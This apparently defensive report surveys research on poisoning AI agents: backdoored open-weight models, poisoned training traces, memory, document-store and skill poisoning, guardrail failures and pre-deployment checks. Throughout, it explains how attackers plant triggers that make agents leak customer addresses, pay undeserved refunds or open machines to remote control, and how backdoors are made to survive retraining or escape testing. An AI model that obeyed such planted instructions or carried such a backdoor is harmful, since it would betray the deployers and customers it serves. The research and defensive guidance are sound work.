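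Boisvert and colleagues found that training on the poisoned traces made the smaller student model much more likely to obey the planted instruction. Before fine-tuning, it obeyed in 17% of shopping tasks and 41% of web tasks. Afterwards, it obeyed in 100% and 92%. They made this comparison because the trigger in these experiments is the planted instruction itself, so the attack could otherwise be seen as ordinary prompt injection.

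The poison may not account for all of that rise. Fine-tuning of any kind makes a weak agent better at using its tools, and the untrained web model completed only 0.6% of its tasks. An agent trained on clean traces might also obey more often than the untrained model did, so it would have been a fairer baseline.

The attacker needs the text to appear twice, once while the teacher agent is recording and again when the finished agent is in use. A courier's tracking page could easily meet both conditions. If the contractor's teacher agent checked parcels on the real site, anyone able to edit that page could have influenced the retailer's agent before the retailer bought it.

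### Why safety filters missed the poison

A careful contractor might run the traces through a guardrail model, which flags suspicious material, before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tried four such models. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned examples the guardrail caught, then the share of clean ones it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | Altered traces, shop | Altered traces, web | Tampered tool, shop | Tampered pages, web |
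|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.19% / 0.62% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.46% / 9.32% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

In most of these results, the guardrail flagged clean traces as often as poisoned ones, so its flags don't help the contractor tell the two apart. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shopping traces because they contained addresses and card details, which any shop has to handle. The one clear success was AprielGuard on tampered web pages, where the planted text openly gives orders to AI agents, which a filter can detect.

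The altered traces contain nothing so blatant. Sending a customer's address to an outside service is theft unless the service is a courier, and Boisvert and colleagues attribute the failures to guardrails that judge each step apart from the rest of the conversation. The contractor might do better with the much simpler check of listing every outside address the agent contacts in the traces. The retailer's agent should contact only a handful, so an unfamiliar one would stand out unless the attacker had registered a name that resembled the courier's.

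Partial filtering may not help much, because so few bad traces are needed. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 20.8% of the 200 poisoned shopping traces, the best result in the shop:

200 × (1 − 0.208) ≈ 158 poisoned traces left

That is well above the 100 that gave a 97% success rate in the altered-trace experiment. The researchers inferred the danger from that threshold and did not report retraining an agent on the filtered data.

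The calculation also depends on how the contractor uses the filter. The test credited a guardrail only when it flagged the exact step that contained the attack. GPT-OSS-Safeguard often flagged a different step in the same trace, such as one with a card number, so a contractor that deleted every flagged trace would remove more of the poison than the test credited. If it lost half of the poisoned traces and half of the clean ones, about 100 poisoned traces would remain among 1,900. The poison would still be 5% of the data, and the contractor would have discarded half of the data it paid for.

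The web result is less certain because filtering might weaken the attack substantially. AprielGuard would leave about 381 of the 1,242 poisoned examples (the paper gives 372). This is more than the 225 that had some effect in the altered-trace experiment but fewer than the 454 that gave near-certain success.

Guardrails did no better once the agents were running. The researchers set two of them, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, to stop a task whenever they detected something suspicious. Shopping agents trained in the tampered environment still leaked data in every task. The web agent's leak rate was 92% with no guardrail, 93% with Granite Guardian and 85% with LlamaFirewall.

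Many other proposed defences have had no such test. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of those cases came with a direct assessment of whether the safeguard worked.

### How common downloaded models are

The contractor's other choice, to build on a downloaded model, is now ordinary business practice. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run or retrain them. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models.

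According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which run on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts daily. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

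The congressional report also covers Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report says US companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. Cursor's own model, Composer 2, started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and went through several further stages of training. Three companies are a small sample, but they show that the retailer's arrangement is not unusual.

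Nobody knows how widely companies use these Chinese models, because sales figures would not reveal use like that of Airbnb and DoorDash. Both companies told investigators that they had paid the developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with any of them. If one of the models misbehaved, neither company would have a contract that obliged the developer to explain why.

The chairs' security argument is mainly about control. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee argue that a company that adopts a model also takes on the influence of whoever trained it, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to their government. They add that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They compare this to the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that the United States later spent billions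 of dollars removing.

This argument would hold even if no Chinese model had been tampered with, because it only gives a reason to think that a government could interfere. Proving that one has would take more specific evidence, such as a trigger that reliably makes a model with the published weights take a harmful action. A September advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which the committees consulted, accuses Chinese companies of copying American models by training on huge numbers of their answers. That accusation concerns how the companies acquired their models' abilities, not whether anyone tampered with the models.

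Many of the backdoor experiments use Qwen models too, but the researchers planted those backdoors themselves. Anyone can plant one in a model from any country and upload the result under a plausible name. The retailer should ask who published the exact copy its contractor downloaded, as well as who made the original.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The contractor's own fine-tuning may not remove harmful behaviour hidden in the downloaded model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code normally and vulnerable code when a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some of these behaviours survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial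 training may instead have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

Those models wrote bad code but did not act on it. Boisvert and colleagues ran the equivalent test on agents. They took models poisoned at high rates, 50% for the shopping agent and 25% for the web agent, and fine-tuned them on clean examples. The shopping backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after as many as 5,000 clean examples. The web backdoor still worked every time, even though the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data.

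The heavy poisoning is realistic, because someone who publishes a model can poison it as much as they like. But the cleaning was mild. Only 70 of the clean examples in the shopping test showed customer service, all of it for an airline, and the rest showed general tool use. The cleaning also changed the model much more gently than the training that planted the backdoor.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result with software-engineering agents. In their experiment, a comment in the code triggered a command that uploaded a file of passwords and keys. Longer training on thousands of clean, successful coding sessions cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one.

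Reinforcement learning removed almost nothing in any of the studies.

| Backdoored agent | At the start | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 7 billion parameters, 50% poison (Boisvert and colleagues) | 100% | above 90% | not tested |
| Shopping, 7 billion, 5% poison (Boisvert and colleagues) | 99.7% | not tested | 99.6% |
| Coding, 7 billion (Zhan and colleagues) | 100% | 20% | 20% |
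| Coding, 30 billion (Zhan and colleagues) | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks doesn't remove the backdoor because those tasks don't contain the trigger, so the payload never appears and is never penalized. Even if it did appear, an agent that leaked an address and then completed the refund would still receive the full reward, because the scoring covers only the task. In the shopping experiment, reinforcement learning raised clean task success from 35% to 45% and left the leak unchanged.

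The disagreement over fine-tuning is harder to explain because nobody has tried both procedures on the same agent. The two studies used different clean data and different scoring. Zhan and colleagues allowed the model one response per test case, while Boisvert and colleagues counted a leak at any point in a task, which can give the model several chances to leak.

Zhan and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why some backdoors last. Let *L* be the backdoor loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the payload when the trigger is present. A small step of clean training changes it roughly as follows:

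*L*(after) ≈ *L*(before) − η (*g*_b · *g*_c)

Here η is the step size. The gradient *g*_b measures how *L* changes with a small change in each weight, and *g*_c does the same for the error on clean examples. If the product of the two gradients is negative, lowering the clean error raises *L* and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. A backdoor therefore lasts longer if it starts out strong and if the contractor's training happens to lower *L* as well. The formula describes only one small step, so it cannot predict the result of thousands.

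An attacker can arrange both conditions before publishing the model. Zhan and colleagues did this with their backdoored 7-billion-parameter model, using their own coding sessions and none of the developer's data. After the developer's clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 20% without the adjustment. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded 76% of the time. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the same adjustment raised the final success rate from 8% to 36%.

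The result for the larger model is weaker evidence of risk than it seems, because a company that compared the backdoored copy with the original would notice the drop in performance. The model solved 101 of 300 coding tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 20 afterwards.

Even the weakened backdoors could be useful to an attacker. If an attacker put the trigger in ten delivery notes and each had an independent 7% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 52% of the time. If each had a 20% chance, that would rise to 89%. Real attempts are probably not independent, as the command-line experiments suggested, but producing delivery notes takes the attacker very little effort.

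Huang and colleagues tried to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. They planted a harmless backdoor of their own on top of the attacker's, then trained the model to ignore it, hoping the attacker's backdoor would disappear too. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original trigger still worked at least partly or set off the second backdoor's action. After the model had learned to ignore the second backdoor, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

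This is the most promising of the cleaning results, but the conditions were favourable. All the experiments used a single 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers also built the attacker's backdoors and their own to the same pattern, in which the model outputs a statement that it has detected the trigger and then acts. A real attacker's backdoor might be less similar to the defender's, so removing the defender's would be less likely to remove it too. Backdoors were also harder to remove when several were planted together, and the first step erased only about 36% of them.

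A contractor that cannot be sure of removing a backdoor could still try to detect it. Boisvert and colleagues tested a method called *Watch the Weights*, which compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find the main directions in which they changed. It then records the range of activation along those directions during normal work and flags anything outside that range. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless shopping-benchmark tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack. If the retailer's agent handled 5,000 harmless conversations a day, staff would have about 4,850 false alarms to review at the 97% rate.

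The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples used to define normal work. In the shopping benchmark, these were mostly general tool-use exercises, so real airline requests looked abnormal. A contractor with a large set of typical conversations known to be clean might get better results, but it would also need the detector less.

### When the attacker controls all the training

*Kerkoporta*, the study by Syros and colleagues, reports the most capable backdoors in this group, with success rates of up to 96.2% in coding agents. Its attacker is a malicious publisher with much more power than a dishonest trace supplier. The publisher chooses all the fine-tuning data and the training method, adds reinforcement learning afterwards, and then releases the model as an improved version of a popular one. The result therefore does not show what someone could achieve by slipping a few traces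 into another company's dataset.

The researchers used models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The trigger came in the result of a tool call, such as a file the agent opened. The payloads deleted the agent's working files, leaked every command someone later typed, or opened the machine to remote control.

Training used about 2,400 clean sessions. In the strongest version, the attacker added 1,200 poisoned sessions and 1,200 matching clean ones without the trigger, which taught the model to act only when the trigger was present. On code repositories that the agents had never seen, the attack worked in 84% to 95% of trials. With 600 poisoned sessions, it worked in 33% to 63%. With 240 or fewer, it never worked on those repositories.

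This seems to conflict with the shopping result, where 100 altered traces were enough. Much of the difference is probably due to how closely the test tasks resembled the training tasks. The shopping agents faced new tasks in the same shop, while the coding agents worked on unfamiliar projects. On tasks like those in their training, the coding agents produced the payload in 86% to 100% of trials, even with half the full dose. Boisvert and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested shopping agents trained with 5% poisoned data on airline tasks. The 7-billion-parameter agent still leaked data 82% of the time, but the 3-billion-parameter agent only 1% of the time.

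The retailer's agent does exactly the work that its traces record, so the low threshold from the shop is a better guide to the retailer's risk than the other set of results.

Planting the backdoor made the coding agents worse at their tasks, and reinforcement learning reversed most of the decline in the smaller one. Its score on a set of command-line tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% and then rose to 35.6%, so a user choosing by that score would have picked the poisoned model. On a harder set of real software problems, its score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and then rose to 40.9%. The backdoor's success rate also rose during reinforcement learning, from 94.8% to 96.2%.

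The 9-billion-parameter model did not recover as well. Its score on the software problems fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there. The score came close to its original level only when the researchers left out runs that exceeded the time limit, which a customer would count as failures.

The attack also left evidence in the model's reasoning. For the backdoor to work on unfamiliar projects, the model had to write there that it had noticed the trigger and would carry out the payload. When the researchers removed those remarks from the training data, the attack's success rate fell to 1% in the smaller model and zero in the larger one. A deployer that can read its agent's reasoning can therefore search for such remarks, although Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked innocent throughout.

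Testing can miss such a backdoor even if a tester happens to use the trigger. The researchers trained one version to act only when the harness included a particular tool. With the tool available, the attack succeeded in 63% of trials on the smaller model and 95% on the larger, but the same trigger had no effect when the tool was missing. Contractors often test a model in a simplified harness because it is quicker, so the retailer should ask for tests in the harness it will use, with every tool connected.

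Researchers planted all of these backdoors, so the success rates don't show how often anyone has done the same to a real supplier or a popular model. The retailer can still use the results to decide what to check first. The publisher of a modified copy has to persuade the contractor to choose it, and the contractor can avoid many such copies by downloading only from the original developer. The contractor has no equally simple protection against a malicious trace supplier, who already knows the retailer's tools and needs to alter only about one session in forty. The retailer should therefore start by finding out who recorded the 4,000 traces and which websites and tools they used.

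## Protecting what an agent remembers and looks up

Even if its model and traces are clean, the retailer's agent still acts on text it reads while working. Suppose the retailer gives it three new sources of text. A memory keeps notes about customers between conversations. A document store holds return policies, product manuals and courier notices, and the harness searches it for relevant passages. A downloaded skill is a file of instructions, and sometimes code, for one kind of task, in this case handling warranty claims. An outsider who tampers with any of these can change what the agent does weeks later without touching the model's weights.

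Although no training takes place, businesses also call this poisoning because it harms them in much the same way. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that ordinary prompt injection needs the hostile text in the context every time, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. A threat analyst explains in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) that the agent may then act on the false entry weeks later, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker. A backdoor in a model's weights has a similar delay, but it differs from a poisoned memory, document or skill in who can plant it and how easily the retailer can remove it.

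| | Who can write to it | How long a change lasts | Whether the deployer can delete it | Whether it spreads between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone who reaches the training data, or the model's publisher | As long as the model is in use | No, and retraining may fail | Yes, through every copy of the model |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads and saves | Until it expires or someone removes it | Yes, but later notes may repeat it | Only if users share a memory |
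| Document store | Staff, suppliers and owners of indexed pages | Until someone removes the document and updates the index | Yes, if someone can find it | Yes, to everyone whose agent searches the store |
| Skill | Its author, its registry, or an agent that writes its own skills | Until someone removes it, though an update can change it | Yes, but not what it has already installed | Yes, to everyone who installs it |

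Deleting a poisoned memory is harder than the table suggests. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one hostile instruction in a tool's reply and followed it through later sessions. When an agent acted on the instruction, its record of doing so could become a new poisoned memory. With the most effective wording, these new memories appeared in 37% to 63% of later sessions that retrieved any poisoned memory, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original entry would have left them in place.

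### From a planted document to a refund

An attack on the retailer's document store could start with a seller who is allowed to upload product information. The seller adds a paragraph claiming that a certain kettle has been recalled and that customers don't have to return it to get a refund.

The store converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks about a broken kettle, the harness converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages with the most similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

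cos(*p*, *q*) = (*p* · *q*) / (|*p*| |*q*|)

A score near 1 means that passage *p* and question *q* are about the same thing, but it doesn't show who wrote the passage or whether it is true. The seller can therefore guess what customers will ask and reword the paragraph until its average score against those questions is high. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) did this with a different embedding model from the one their target agents used. With two of the four language models they tested, the agents still retrieved the planted text about 94% of the time.

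The harness then puts the paragraph in the context beside the genuine returns policy, and the model treats both as facts about the shop. It requests a $180 refund, and the harness pays it. The risk depends partly on how the agent uses stored text. In tests by Torres and colleagues, an agent that treated memories as examples of past work was the least likely to act on false ones, but it obeyed ordinary prompt injections 92% of the time.

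The best-known early attack of this kind is AgentPoison, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024. They planted entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base and optimised a trigger so that queries containing it would retrieve them. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that the entries were retrieved 82% of the time and that the attack achieved its final aim 62.6% of the time. AgentPoison is a limited guide to ordinary risk, mainly because its attacker could write directly to the store. In more recent attacks, the attacker only needs to send an email or publish a page.

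### How often planted text works

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in documents that a user might give an assistant, such as news articles and legal filings. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, simulated a back-office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports over 60 sessions. Some of its incoming documents contained false bank details and similar items. The table compares the results of these and the other experiments, all run without special defences.

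| Study | Agents tested | Planted text stored | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | Email assistants, five memory systems, four models | about 98% | about 60% activation |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Agent tasks, six models | 6.5% to 97% | 3% to 66% of related tasks, start to finish |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw, one model | 34% | 17% of stored entries |
| Dash and colleagues | Hermes, same model | 67% | 65% of stored entries |
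| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems, one model, simple wording | 61% to 99% | 8% to 21% of later tasks |
| Motwani | Back-office assistant, six models | 6% to 100% | 2% to 93% of planted items |

The table's last column mixes several measures, so it can't be used to rank the attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues also report that models acted on a poisoned memory in 60% to 89% of related agent tasks, but that range includes only cases in which the memory had already reached the model. The 3% to 66% range in the table covers the whole attack and is the better guide to risk.

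The two agents that Dash and colleagues tested ran on the same model, so the difference between them comes from the software around it. The average attack success rate was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, calculated by multiplying the storage rate by the later-effect rate for each kind of attack and averaging the results. Hermes saves more readily and loads its saved notes at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it. A deployer can choose between these designs without changing its model.

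The subject of the later task also matters. In the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, planted memories succeeded in at most 5% of tasks unrelated to them. This offers the retailer little protection, because its agent handles refunds all day. A full memory helps somewhat more, because the planted entry has to compete with others. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, but in the most vulnerable system it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

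In Motwani's results from November 2026, the choice of model mattered greatly: Claude Haiku 5.5 let 2% of planted items through, while Llama 4 Maverick let through 93%. But Haiku's caution also kept it from saving five of eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in documents. The planted texts were simple and not adapted to any defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

### Companies already plant memories

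Microsoft (2026) reported in February that legitimate businesses were trying to plant favourable instructions in people's AI assistants. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, its researchers found 50 different such prompts from 31 companies. Many were in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software lets any website add such a button.

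Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many worked. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its own product. Pulipaka and colleagues provide better evidence that real products were vulnerable. They took 25 of their attacks that had already succeeded and tried them by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, where 24 of the 25 worked on each site. This shows that the method works on real products, but it doesn't show how often a new attempt would work.

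Skills give attackers a more direct route, because an agent is supposed to follow their instructions. Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 284 distinct attacks on agents and classed 51 as attacks through skills and other reused components. That count reflects what researchers have studied, not how common malicious skills are. The review also warns that a skill can change after a security scan, or keep its harmful part in a separate file or a package that it installs. Criminals already distribute harmful packages through public registries. Yang and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the security firm Socket on TrapDoor, a cryptocurrency stealer found in 34 packages across three registries of ordinary software. A skill that installed one of these packages would also install the stealer.

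An agent can also write a bad skill itself. Hermes turns completed tasks into reusable procedures, and Dash and colleagues got a hostile step into 58% of the procedures they targeted. Of those, 62% affected a later session. The agent treats each run without an error as confirmation, so a harmful step that causes no error can become a settled part of the procedure.

### What a deployer can do

The retailer should first decide what its agent needs to remember. Order records are already in a database, so the agent can look them up each time instead of keeping its own notes. Keeping fewer notes gives attackers fewer to poison, though customers may have to repeat a preference.

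Any remaining memory should be separate for each customer, and the harness, not the model, should enforce this. A false note from one customer's conversation then cannot affect another customer, but the agent also cannot apply a useful lesson from one customer to the next. Separation does not protect the shared document store, or stop a courier's page from planting the same note in many memories one by one.

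**Recording who wrote each entry** is the defence with the strongest evidence, provided the harness acts on the record. Motwani compared three groups of agents. The first had no defence, and the second could see whether an entry came from the user or from outside. The third could see this too, and its harness required the user's approval before an outside entry could start an action or supply its details.

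| Model | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed unaided, no defence | Requests completed unaided, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
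| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 86% |

Labels alone are enough for only some models, so a deployer that changes models could lose its protection without noticing. Enforcement removes most of this dependence on the model. The last two columns show that when no attacker is present, enforcement lowers the share of requests that the agent completes correctly without involving the user by 3 to 14 percentage points. At 5,000 requests a day, that would mean 150 to 700 more interruptions or failures daily.

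The label has to stay attached when the agent rewrites the text. In Motwani's tests, setting expiry dates only on word-for-word copies of outside text achieved nothing, because the agent's own summaries still contained the poisoned content. The harness should also keep trusted and untrusted notes apart. When it merged them, the user's own answers inherited the untrusted label and expired, and cautious models prompted the user for the same details again. Using the label only to rank suspect entries lower in search results is too weak. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found one such ranking system statistically indistinguishable from no defence.

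A record of origin does not prove that an entry is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) gives the example of a hijacked plugin that is allowed to write to memory and whose false entries carry a valid signature. The retailer also has a problem that Motwani's experiment leaves out. The user in that experiment is an honest employee, but the retailer's users include customers who want refunds they aren't owed. The retailer should trust what customers say about their delivery preferences, but not what they say its staff have agreed to refund.

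For the same reason, a staff member should approve any lasting entry that affects money, permissions or where data goes. This takes staff time and fails when they approve entries without reading them. In Motwani's simulation with Llama, 15% of attacks got through when the user approved half of the bad requests, and none did when the user always refused them. Staff should also approve each new skill, including any the agent writes, as a fixed version that cannot update itself.

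Expiry dates limit how long an unnoticed entry can do harm, but they also delete genuine facts. In Motwani's tests, when untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, the right detail was missing for 1% to 7% of ordinary requests, partly because some models had never saved it. Expiry doesn't stop an attack that activates before the deadline, so short periods suit facts that change often, such as a courier's temporary delays.

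Treating retrieved text as untrusted means marking it as outside material and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that this cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored planted preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 4.6%, but cut DeepSeek V4-Pro's rate only from 96.2% to 78.8%. A more carefully optimised warning kept the rate at or below 6.2% in all six models. An attacker who could see how the defence worked then raised it to 64.6% in Kimi K2.6.

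A guardrail model can also screen the text, though false statements are harder to catch than commands. Torres and colleagues tested a ChatGPT-based detector that recognised 85% of planted commands but only 6% of politely worded false claims. Their own system checks entries when the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. At its strictest setting, the system kept average attack success below 12% on three of four models, but they did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks at the time of saving become much weaker when the attacker splits the malicious content across several entries or leaves it dormant until a later trigger.

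Screening seems to add little computation. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences together on harmless conversations and measured 4.5% more tokens and no detectable loss of accuracy. However, the filter that checked retrieved memories withheld at least one memory in 14.9% of questions, and a blind review found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. The retailer would care if the missing memory were a customer's allergy or changed address, even if average accuracy stayed the same.

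Finally, the retailer should keep dated versions of its memory, documents and skills that it can restore. These are cheap to store, but restoring a week-old version also loses a week of genuine entries. Removing everything from one bad source is more precise, which is another reason to record where each entry came from. In a test with 30 hostile entries, *memorywire* (2026) found this the best of seven recovery methods. The method failed when a hostile instruction was part of an otherwise genuine note from a trusted source, and a person has to separate the instruction from the note. Restoring an earlier version cannot take back a refund the agent has already paid or an address it has already sent.

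## Checking data and models before deployment

Before the retailer's agent handles a real refund, someone should check where its data and model came from, what the data contains and how the finished model behaves. The checks go in that order because the early ones take little effort and the later ones depend on them. A clean scan does not protect the retailer if the contractor then installs a different copy of the model.

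### Where the data and the model came from

The main government guidance on checking data and models before deployment is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system receives), according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. Its advice includes tracking data provenance, signing trusted revisions of data and working on secure infrastructure, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025).

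The contractor should begin with an inventory. For the retailer's agent, it would list the model's publisher and exact version, the 4,000 traces, the people, websites and tools that produced them, and any teacher agent. Copies of a model need their own entries, because a contractor that records only the original model's name may be running an altered copy. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SilentCall* that other people quickly repackage popular models in compressed form, and that anyone who does so can add a backdoor.

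The inventory should identify each file by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing one character in the traces produces a completely different hash, so the contractor can compute the hash on delivery and again before training to confirm that nobody edited the file in between. Hashes would also have exposed the expired-domain attack on image datasets if the maintainers had published one for each picture. A practical drawback is that a picture's hash also changes when a website merely resizes it.

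A hash on the same page as the file gives little protection, since an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other. A digital signature addresses this because the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a model-signing tool in 2025 that hashes every file in a model and signs the whole list.

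A valid signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was clean when it was signed. If a supplier slips 100 altered traces into the 4,000 and then signs the set, the signature will still be valid. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself. Checking a signature reveals either kind of tampering only if it happened after signing.

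An AI bill of materials puts the inventory into a form that software can read. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats that companies already use to list the parts of ordinary software, have fields for models and datasets. The bill is mostly useful after something goes wrong. If the contractor learns that one trace supplier was dishonest, it can search for every agent it trained on that supplier's data. But the bill depends on honest entries, and a supplier can hide a model's origin by renaming the model.

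Suppliers can fill many of the gaps if the contractor asks for answers that someone can check:

- Who recorded each trace, and can the supplier withdraw one person's work?
- Which websites and tools did the teacher agent use, and who could edit them?
- Who could change the traces between recording and delivery?
- Which exact model did the publisher start from, and what training did it add?
- What did the supplier's own screening remove, and can the contractor see examples?

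Model files also have to be scanned before anyone loads them, because they can carry ordinary malware that runs as soon as a computer opens them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes conventional malware scanning as part of the first line of defence. Such a scan examines code, so it will not find a backdoor that exists only in the learned weights.

### Screening the training data

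The contractor has the traces, so it can check them for poisoned data before training. General-purpose guardrail models mostly failed to detect such data, but the contractor has information about the retailer's business that those models lack.

A check of the training data can list every outside address and also look for conditions that always accompany a particular action. A backdoor works only if the model learns to link a trigger to a payload, so the training data must contain that link. In the training set that Pallakonda and colleagues built, every conversation dated 2026 contained an upload of the user's credentials and none with an earlier date did, so counting tool calls by year would have exposed the link.

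That count works because the payload was an extra call. It would not reveal an undeserved refund, which uses the same tool and format as a deserved one. To find one, the contractor would need the retailer to share its order records, and would then have to check whether a return or complaint justified each recorded refund.

Other methods train a model on the data and examine how it represents each example internally, because poisoned examples may form a separate group. Pallakonda and colleagues cite two of these, spectral signatures and activation clustering. Both need the training examples, so a retailer that receives only the finished model cannot use them.

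Watching the training run cannot replace screening. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mix of clean and poisoned data, changing only the random seed. The final training errors differed by less than 0.007, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The contractor also cannot screen data it never sees. For a downloaded model, that includes the pretraining text and usually the publisher's fine-tuning data, so the contractor has to test the model directly.

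### How Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers

Nobody can try every phrase that might be a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that takes its candidates from the model's own output. It relies on their finding that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model invents one, and a poisoned model often reproduces poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
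2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how strongly the model reacts in ways typical of a trigger.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is an average over prompts *p* for each candidate *x*:

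*L*(*x*) = average of [ γ *L*_attention(*x*, *p*) + δ *L*_entropy(*x*, *p*) + ζ *L*_divergence(*x*, *p*) ]

A low score marks a likely trigger, and γ, δ and ζ weight the terms. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others. The attention term is low when the prompt's tokens draw little on the candidate, because poisoned models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. The entropy term is low when the output becomes very predictable. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

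The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor, and one working fragment is enough to expose a poisoned model.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It found 36 of the 41 that had learned to reply with a fixed hostile phrase and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

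However, the test cases were favourable. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-phrase models contained the trigger, compared with about one in forty in the shopping attack, and heavier poisoning probably leaves more for the model to memorise. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the approach on their own backdoor, with a trigger in roughly 5% of the training examples, they found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

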